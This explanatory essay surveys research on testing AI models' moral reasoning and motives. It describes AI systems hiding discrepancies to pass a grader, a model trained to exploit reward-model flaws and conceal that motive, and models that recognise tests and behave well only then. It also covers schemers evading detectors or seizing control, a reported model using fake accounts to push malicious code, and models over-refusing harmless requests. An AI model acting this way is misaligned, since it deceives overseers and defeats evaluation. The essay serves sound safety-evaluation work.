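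The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which used ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant stories with no bearing on the moral question. Zhu and Lazar (2026) report in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this study found irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different cases and measured different things. A distraction might change a model's verdict without changing its list of relevant features, and an evaluator who scored only the list would miss this.

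### High-minded justifications

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared what models choose with how they justify it. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models judged which of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development each response fit. People at stage 1 reason about avoiding punishment, those at stage 4 about following society's rules, and those at stage 6 about universal principles. The judges put 86% of the responses at stage 5 or 6, compared with roughly 20% for people. They put only 10% at stage 4, where about half of people typically reason.

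In some models, the justification and the choice didn't match. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, giving stage 5 or 6 arguments for actions that fit stage 3 or 4 better. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral decoupling*, and suggest that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning in training, separately from whatever determines their choices. But this was a minority pattern, and across all the models the association between reasoning and choice was fairly strong, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

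A choice may also not belong to any one stage. One person might refuse to steal the drug because he is afraid of prison, and another because he thinks everyone would agree to a system that protects property. Only their reasons put them at different stages. A stage 6 argument for a "stage 4 action" is therefore not necessarily incoherent. It would be stronger evidence of incoherence if a model endorsed a principle that forbids stealing and then recommended the theft. For future work, Kasat and colleagues propose dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding response conflicts with the logically correct action. They also acknowledge that people still need to check the AI judges' classifications.

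### Coherence as a prerequisite

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, try to avoid deciding which moral reasons are good ones. They argue that a model can't follow any moral standard unless its choices form a coherent policy, and they propose four conditions for this:

- *Verdict stability (S):* rewording a case does not change the choice.
- *Monotonicity (M):* as the stakes rise, the model may change its choice at some point but does not go back and forth.
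- *Decisiveness (D):* the model makes the same choice nearly every time it faces the same case.
- *Pareto viability (P):* if everyone affected prefers an option and the relevant authorities permit it, the model chooses it.

Each condition has a score with a maximum of 1. For example, if a model takes an action in a share p of runs, its decisiveness is 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 50% and 0.64 when p is 90%. The overall score is

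C = (S × M × D × P)^(1/4),

with any negative value of P counted as 0. A model that completely fails one condition therefore scores 0 overall.

The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model had to decide whether to stop a chemical spill without its manager's approval. In another, it had to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, someone considering a financial service asked about its data policy, and the model could either answer or send a link, which it had been told was preferable. The researchers wrote each case in five wordings at five levels of stakes and ran every model 100 times on each combination. They also ran versions in which extra facts settled what the model should do.

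Rewording a case without altering anything morally relevant caused changes of up to 99 percentage points in how often a model acted. For eight of the nine models, the largest change was more than 50 points.

A high score doesn't mean that a model's policy is right. In the data-policy job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always disclosed the details, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions to hold back in 85–90% of cases, yet they scored 0.81 and 0.80. Claude's firm preference for openness was defensible in the ambiguous cases, but it caused errors when the facts made openness the worse option, much as premise 2 predicts. Claude went on disclosing details after the legal team reported mistakes in the internal documents and the customer said she would rather read the policy online. Its Pareto viability (P) was 0.43. Since P = 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices, it was right in about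 72% of the cases that had a clear answer.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models may not yet be the kind of thing that alignment can apply to. This is too strong a conclusion to draw from three dilemmas, each designed to have two defensible answers. In a separate test, they offered models a chance to trade on inside information and varied only the randomness of the models' outputs. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B refused at every setting, so for at least some models, some verdicts don't depend on that randomness.

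### Writing the marking scheme

For each dilemma in *MoReBench* (Chiu and colleagues, 2026), philosophers wrote a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a good analysis should meet. An AI judge then checks a model's analysis against the rubric. Strong models scored only about 60–75%.

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar replied that these scores underestimate the models, because the philosophers had listed considerations while the models had written essays. When they wrote rubrics for 100 of the cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6%, 88.0% and 89.0% of the content of the human rubrics. In another comparison, considerations found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered those found only in the human ones by 2.26 to 1. Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the human criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. Rewriting them raised the average score of the models'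 original analyses from 70.9% to 89.3%.

The low scores therefore came partly from how the benchmark marked the answers. But writing rubrics doesn't separate strong models from weak ones very well. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model covered 86.2% of the human rubrics, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its essays scored 53.5% and Gemini's scored 71.9%. Zhu and Lazar think even small models have most of the moral knowledge the task requires. Alternatively, a long list of standard considerations may be enough to cover most of a rubric.

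Even a model that lists all the relevant considerations might not act on them. It could write that an elderly customer's small pension matters and then, as a support agent, recommend the expensive plan. Zhu and Lazar did not test the models in such a position. They say a model can do well at writing rubrics and still fail in messier settings, and that their results don't settle whether its judgements come from the right sort of reasons.

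### From knowing to doing

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on them. He acknowledges that his laboratory has mostly studied analytical competence, but two of the studies he describes come closer to examining practical competence.

*Blind Refusal* tested how models respond when users ask for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and helping would have harmed nobody. In others the model had good reason to refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, so whether the rule deserved obedience seems to have had little effect on their responses. Grok tended to help in both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar attributes the failures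 to training rather than to an inability to tell good rules from bad ones.

*Incoherent Values?* used sets of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before. Models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. The researchers then had them choose between each statement and an unrelated alternative, which only meant picking one of the two. A model that prefers the better outcomes should choose them more often, but the best models' choices followed this pattern only 70–80% of the time.

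Lazar argues that coherence is the key to good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, because an incoherent agent's next judgements can't be predicted from its past ones. This is a good reason to distrust an incoherent model, but a weaker reason to trust a coherent one, which may be consistently wrong.

### Do the scores predict behaviour?

None of these studies checked whether a model's competence score predicted how well it behaved in new kinds of cases. Both of Kilov and colleagues' studies, and Zhu and Lazar's, scored written analyses or lists. Kasat and colleagues compared justifications with choices in the same response. Chiu and colleagues found that scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict scores in moral reasoning.

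Libert and colleagues came closest, because they scored the same models in three different jobs:

| Model | Chemical spill | Data policy | Elderly customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
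| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

They report that success in one job did not predict success in another. The correlation is −0.58 between the spill and the data policy, −0.34 between the data policy and the customer, and 0.38 between the spill and the customer. With only nine models, none of these is clearly different from zero. A developer who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on the spill would have had no warning that it scored 0.21 on the data policy. These correlations are between coherence scores, so they don't measure whether coherent models go on to act well.

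Snoswell and colleagues, citing other researchers' work on alignment failures, say that a model's understanding of moral concepts doesn't predict whether its behaviour will conform to them. Haas and colleagues count a model as competent only if its outputs depend on the relevant considerations, so this claim doesn't refute their view. But it means that a high score for naming those considerations is not the evidence of reliability that Haas and colleagues have in mind.

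## How to design a test that separates reasons from actions

A model's score for naming moral considerations doesn't show which of them it acts on. To find out, evaluators have to put the model in situations where different reasons would lead to different actions. Psychologists have done this with people for decades, because people can't always report their motives accurately either.

### Two experiments on people

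In 1981, Daniel Batson and colleagues at the University of Kansas published a study of why people help someone who is suffering. People might help out of concern for the sufferer, or because suffering is unpleasant to watch and helping ends it. Both reasons lead people to help if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only concern gives them a reason to help if they can easily leave.

Forty-four women each watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. Elaine was an actress on videotape. She seemed to find the shocks very painful, and after two rounds an experimenter asked the participant whether she would take Elaine's place. The researchers had told half the women that they would have to watch all of Elaine's rounds, and the other half that they could leave after two. They also showed each woman a questionnaire that Elaine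 had supposedly filled in, with answers either much like the participant's own or very different, because they expected people to feel more concern for someone like themselves.

The table shows how many offered to take Elaine's place.

| | Elaine seemed similar | Elaine seemed different |
|---|---|---|
| Had to keep watching | 82% | 64% |
| Could leave | 91% | 18% |

If all of the women had been relieving their own distress, the rate of helping should have fallen sharply in both columns once they could leave, but it did so only when Elaine seemed different. Each group had just 11 women, so 18% is two people, but a second experiment with 48 women gave a similar result. It used a placebo and a cover story to influence whether participants interpreted their feelings about Elaine as concern or as distress. Among those who could leave, 83% of the women who thought they felt concern offered to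 help, compared with 33% of those who thought they felt distress.

Neither experiment ruled out every selfish reason for helping. A woman who leaves no longer has to watch, but she may feel guilty afterward, and perhaps guiltier if Elaine was like her. Batson's group later tested whether guilt explained the helping by giving some participants a good excuse not to help, which should remove most of the guilt. People who felt concern still tended to help.

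Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett used a different separating case in 1973, at a nursery school at Stanford University. They chose 51 children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. While the certificate was on offer, a child might have been drawing for fun or to earn it. One or two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom with no certificate on offer. The children who had been promised a certificate spent 8.6% of their free time drawing, compared with 18.1% for those who had received it as a surprise and 16.7% for those who had received nothing.

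All the children had liked drawing beforehand, so the promise of a certificate seems to have changed why some of them drew. The surprise group shows that receiving a certificate did not have this effect by itself. An evaluator who had seen only the promised group might have concluded that these children had never much liked drawing. Tests that retrain a model carry a similar risk, since the training may create some of the motive that the evaluator then measures.

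Batson could put each woman in only one of his four groups, so he learned about the groups' reasons but not any individual woman's. Evaluators can run the same model through all four conditions thousands of times, and the model has no memory of earlier runs. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this puts researchers in a far stronger position with AI than with people, since experiments on people are slow, expensive and subject to ethical limits.

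### The order of a test for a model

Suppose an accounting firm uses a model to check that its clients' ledgers match their bank statements. The model has done well, but its grader is a program that checks only whether the totals agree. The firm wants to know whether the model is trying to get the accounts right. A test could go in this order:

1. List the operative reasons that would each explain the model's good record.
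2. Build cases on which those reasons call for different actions.
3. Change one feature of a case, or one of the model's beliefs, and hold the rest fixed.
4. Compare the effect of the change with the reason the model states.
5. Write down a prediction and check it on cases held back until then.

The firm might list three reasons the model could have: a goal of keeping accurate accounts, a goal of passing the check, or a learned habit of never leaving an item open. If the files explain a £340 difference, all three lead the model to correct the ledger. Cases where nothing explains the difference are more useful, because the model can then report it or hide it by entering it under miscellaneous expenses.

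| Case | Wants accurate accounts | Wants to pass the check | Never leaves an item open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The files explain the difference | Corrects the ledger | Corrects the ledger | Corrects the ledger |
| Unexplained, and the check covers only totals | Reports it | Hides it | Hides it |
| Unexplained, and the check also looks for hidden differences | Reports it | Reports it | Hides it |

The test needs both kinds of unexplained case. A model that hides the £340 when the check covers only totals may be doing so because of the check or out of habit, and the firm needs the case in the last row to find out which.

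For step 3, the firm takes one ledger and changes only the sentence that describes the check. Say the model reports the difference in 35% of runs when the check covers only totals, and in 90% when it also looks for hidden differences. Changing the check then raises reporting by 55 percentage points. A model that cared only about accuracy would report nearly every time in both versions, and one with only the habit would hardly ever report. Something other than the check must have led the model to report in 35% of the totals-only runs.

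Suppose the model explains that it entered the £340 under miscellaneous because the sum was too small to matter. The firm can test this explanation by changing the sum to £34,000. If the model hides the larger sum just as often, the size of the sum wasn't an operative reason. The explanation also leaves out the check, which was an operative reason.

The firm can then predict that the model will hide an unexplained difference in payroll or stock records about 65% of the time when the check covers only totals, and about 10% of the time otherwise. Payroll and stock records make a better test than more ledgers, which would be in-distribution. If the model reports every payroll difference, the reason the firm found is real but applies only to ledgers.

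If the model might treat a sentence about the check as a trick, evaluators can instead train two copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. No test can identify a reason that nobody listed, or distinguish the right-making feature from a proxy that accompanies it in every case anyone can obtain or construct.

### How much a pass is worth

How far a result should change the firm's mind depends on how likely it was under each of the rival reasons:

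odds after = odds before × P(results | well-meaning) / P(results | grader-pleaser).

Here a well-meaning model aims for accurate accounts, while a grader-pleaser aims to pass the check. Suppose the firm initially thinks its model is equally likely to be either. On ordinary tests, both kinds behave well 98% of the time. Each pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.98, or 1, so the odds are still even after a thousand passes.

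On separating cases, suppose the well-meaning model behaves well 95% of the time and the grader-pleaser 30%. Each pass now multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, and each failure divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14. If the model passes nine cases out of ten,

(0.95/0.30)⁹ × (0.05/0.70) ≈ 2,300,

so the result favours the well-meaning model by about 2,300 to 1. With ten passes out of ten, it would be about 101,000 to 1.

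These odds depend on the 95% and 30% estimates being accurate. If grader-pleasers behave well on 60% of such cases, perhaps because the evaluator misjudged what they would think the grader wants, nine passes in ten favour the well-meaning model by only about 8 to 1. Evaluators can estimate the rates by running the same cases on models deliberately trained to have each aim, though a motive that arose by accident may affect behaviour differently from one that was trained in deliberately.

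The calculation also compares only two kinds of model. A third kind, which has a long-term goal of its own and behaves well whenever misbehaving might jeopardize that goal, could pass all ten cases too. A pass would therefore give the firm good evidence that its model isn't a grader-pleaser, but no evidence that it isn't this third kind.

### When the model recognises the test

Suppose the grader-pleaser recognises 80% of the separating cases as tests of its honesty, and behaves well on 98% of those. On the other 20% it behaves well 30% of the time, as before. Its overall rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 30%, or 84.4%, and nine passes in ten are now worth

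(0.95/0.844)⁹ × (0.05/0.156) ≈ 0.9.

The same nine passes now very slightly favour the grader-pleaser.

| Tests the grader-pleaser recognises | How often it behaves well | Odds for the well-meaning model after nine passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 2,300 to 1 |
| 20% | 43.6% | 98 to 1 |
| 50% | 64% | 4.9 to 1 |
| 80% | 84.4% | 0.9 to 1 |

More tests can make up for this if the model recognises each one independently. At 80% recognition, 190 passes in 200 would favour the well-meaning model by about 66,000 to 1. But tests from one evaluator often have something in common, such as invented company names or a suspiciously convenient temptation. A grader-pleaser that notices the pattern may recognise the whole batch and behave well 98% of the time. Telling the two models apart then depends on the difference between 95% and 98%, and nobody knows either rate that precisely.

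It would help more to find out which tests the model failed to recognise. Two passes on cases it took to be real would favour the well-meaning model by ten to one, far stronger evidence than nine passes in a mixed batch of ten. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its chain of thought, so an evaluator who relies on the chain of thought to sort cases will count some recognised tests as unrecognised.

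Evaluators already disagree about real results for this reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic and the institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested. Newer models behaved better, but the two organisations disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being evaluated. Both explanations predict better behaviour, so the scores can't settle the disagreement. That would take a test for which the explanations predict different results, such as comparing the same models on evaluations they do and don't recognise as evaluations.

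Mythos 5's own result is less ambiguous, because a model that recognises a test and wants to look good has little reason to fail it so badly. For the same reason, failures on such tests are usually stronger evidence than passes.

### The auditing game

All of this assumes that the evaluators' list of possible reasons includes the right one. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could discover a reason they hadn't been told about. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in *reward models*, the models that score responses during training, and not to reveal this objective. They then asked four teams to investigate the model.

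The teams could use behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internals, and searches of its training data, though not every team had all three. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data. The team without that access failed, while the others found the objective and some of the flaws the model was exploiting.

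This is encouraging for auditors with full access, though the training data may have made their task unusually easy. It included invented documents describing the flaws, such as a supposed preference for chocolate in recipes, so anyone who found them had something close to a written account of the motive. When a motive arises by accident during reinforcement learning, the training data may contain no such documents. Outside evaluators often can't see the training data, so their position is more like that of the team that failed.

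Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, so that anyone could practise on it. They first trained it on the same documents, which described about 50 supposed flaws. They then rewarded it for exploiting 46 of them, and it also exploited the five they had held back. One would predict this of a model that aims to do whatever reward models like, but not of one that has learned 46 separate habits. Another copy, trained only to imitate high-scoring responses, generalized less well to the held-back flaws.

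In the last stage of training, Sheshadri and colleagues had another AI interrogate the model over several turns, and trained the model to prefer responses that hid its motive. Before this stage, the model would explain that it had added film recommendations because reward models favoured them. Afterwards, it described the recommendations as valuable suggestions for anyone who wanted to learn more. It almost never admitted its real motive, even to an interrogator that already knew it.

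Two indirect techniques had worked on the original model. Having it write the user's side of a conversation revealed something about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it complete a passage about an assistant with strange habits did so in 11.4%. Even at the lower rate, an auditor who draws 100 samples has a 70% chance of getting at least one clue, though the auditor must still recognise it. On the rebuilt model, both techniques found almost nothing.

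The researchers got better results with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. Among the 20 features that were most active at a certain point in the model's conversations, one became active when the model put a country's population in brackets, urged a user to vote, or used needless decimal places. It was also active on the documents about the flaws. Because these habits look unrelated, a shared internal feature is good evidence of a shared cause. The tool had been built for the original Llama model and could be used without access to the new training data, so it might help the kind of team that failed in 2025.

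But Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for. The feature also responds to chemistry terms and discussions of technology in ordinary text, so an auditor who didn't know the objective might well have passed over it. They didn't run a new game with the rebuilt model, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the objective. They also didn't disable the feature to see whether the habits stopped, so it may be a sign of the motive without helping to produce the behaviour.

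### Options too dangerous to test

Some cases that would separate reasons from actions are too dangerous to test. Carlsmith argues that the central difficulty in giving an advanced AI safe motives is that nobody can test them both safely and directly. If developers depend on a model's motives to stop it from seizing control, at some point it will have a real opportunity to do so. The only direct test is to give the model that opportunity, and if the model takes it, the developers don't get another try. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

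He doesn't think the problem is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. But an AI is harder to judge than Bob for several reasons. Its work may be too complicated for evaluators to tell whether it has behaved well, even on safe inputs. Fewer inputs are safe as the model becomes more capable, since a model that is very good at manipulation might be dangerous just to talk to. The model may also be a schemer that behaves well in order to reach the inputs on which it could take control. On safe inputs, a competent schemer behaves just like a model with safe motives.

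Researchers could fake the opportunity, as Batson faked Elaine's shocks. Carlsmith worries that a model more intelligent than its evaluators will recognise the fake opportunity and wait for a real one. Some opportunities, such as those that would follow years of technological progress, are also much easier to recognise as fake than to fake convincingly. If researchers learned to edit a model's beliefs directly, they might be able to make it believe in the opportunity without staging an elaborate scenario. Adding random noise to the model's internals might also reveal tendencies it would otherwise hide. Carlsmith thinks such methods are worth having but doesn't believe developers can count on them.

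Detecting a schemer doesn't get rid of it. Carlsmith distinguishes training a model against a detector from using the detector only to check the finished model. Suppose half of the models a company trains are schemers, and a detector catches 90% of them with no false alarms. If the company discards every model that fails and starts again, one in eleven of the models it keeps will be a schemer. If it instead trains its models against the detector, and the schemers learn to evade it so well that it catches only 10%, schemers will make up 47% of the models the company keeps. Checking finished models can cause the same problem more slowly if the company keeps adjusting its training methods until the detector finds nothing.

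Indirect evidence can still accumulate, and Carlsmith himself makes a version of this reply. He imagines training an AI not to press a button that would give it more computing power, even when pressing it would help with its task. The AI has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. To predict how it will behave when it meets one, developers can keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of its training, then test it with each group for the first time. If it never presses the button, the developers have good reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided the AI isn't trying to mislead the developers.

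This kind of evidence builds up slowly. If a model behaves well in 20 new kinds of situation, developers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 14% for new kinds of situation. After 300 successes, they can rule out a rate above 1%. That may be enough for a model that reconciles accounts, where someone can find and correct a mistake, but it is a poor guarantee if a single failure would be catastrophic.

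The figures also assume that the next situation comes from the same range as those already tested. A model's first real chance at power may differ from every safe situation in ways that matter, much as power is said to corrupt people who behaved well without it. To keep the difference small, Carlsmith recommends that developers never increase a model's abilities at the same time as they first expose it to dangerous options. They should make it more capable while it has no such options, test it again, and only then expose it to them. He contrasts giving a kind and honest person the chance to rob you with giving them that chance after a drug has transformed their mind.

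He also distinguishes between having better grounds for trusting an AI than a person and having good enough grounds to accept the risk. Developers might soon meet the first standard for an AI of roughly human ability, because they can test it far more thoroughly than a person in the same position and partly examine its internals. But the risk might still be too high, because nobody has good grounds for giving a person the power to take over the world.

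### Checking a company's own evidence

AI companies already have to make judgements of this kind about their own models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it didn't know about. It cited four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarially designed training, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It argued that each kind showed such misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and drew the stronger conclusion from all four together.

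This argument is reasonable if the four pieces of evidence can fail separately. If each cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, and they are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 81. But a model that recognises tests could undermine the alignment results, and probably also much of what Anthropic believes about its earlier models, because those models were tested too. If two of the four pieces then count for nothing, the factor falls to 9. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

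METR examined this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the company's account of its tests and did not run the models themselves. Anthropic has since described a higher level of access for independent evaluators, but METR's reviewers started before that announcement and did not have this access.

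Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Reviewers in this position can check whether a company's conclusions follow from the evidence it reports, but they can't easily tell whether the models recognised the tests that produced that evidence. To find out, they would need to run their own separating cases, or at least read the transcripts of the company's tests.
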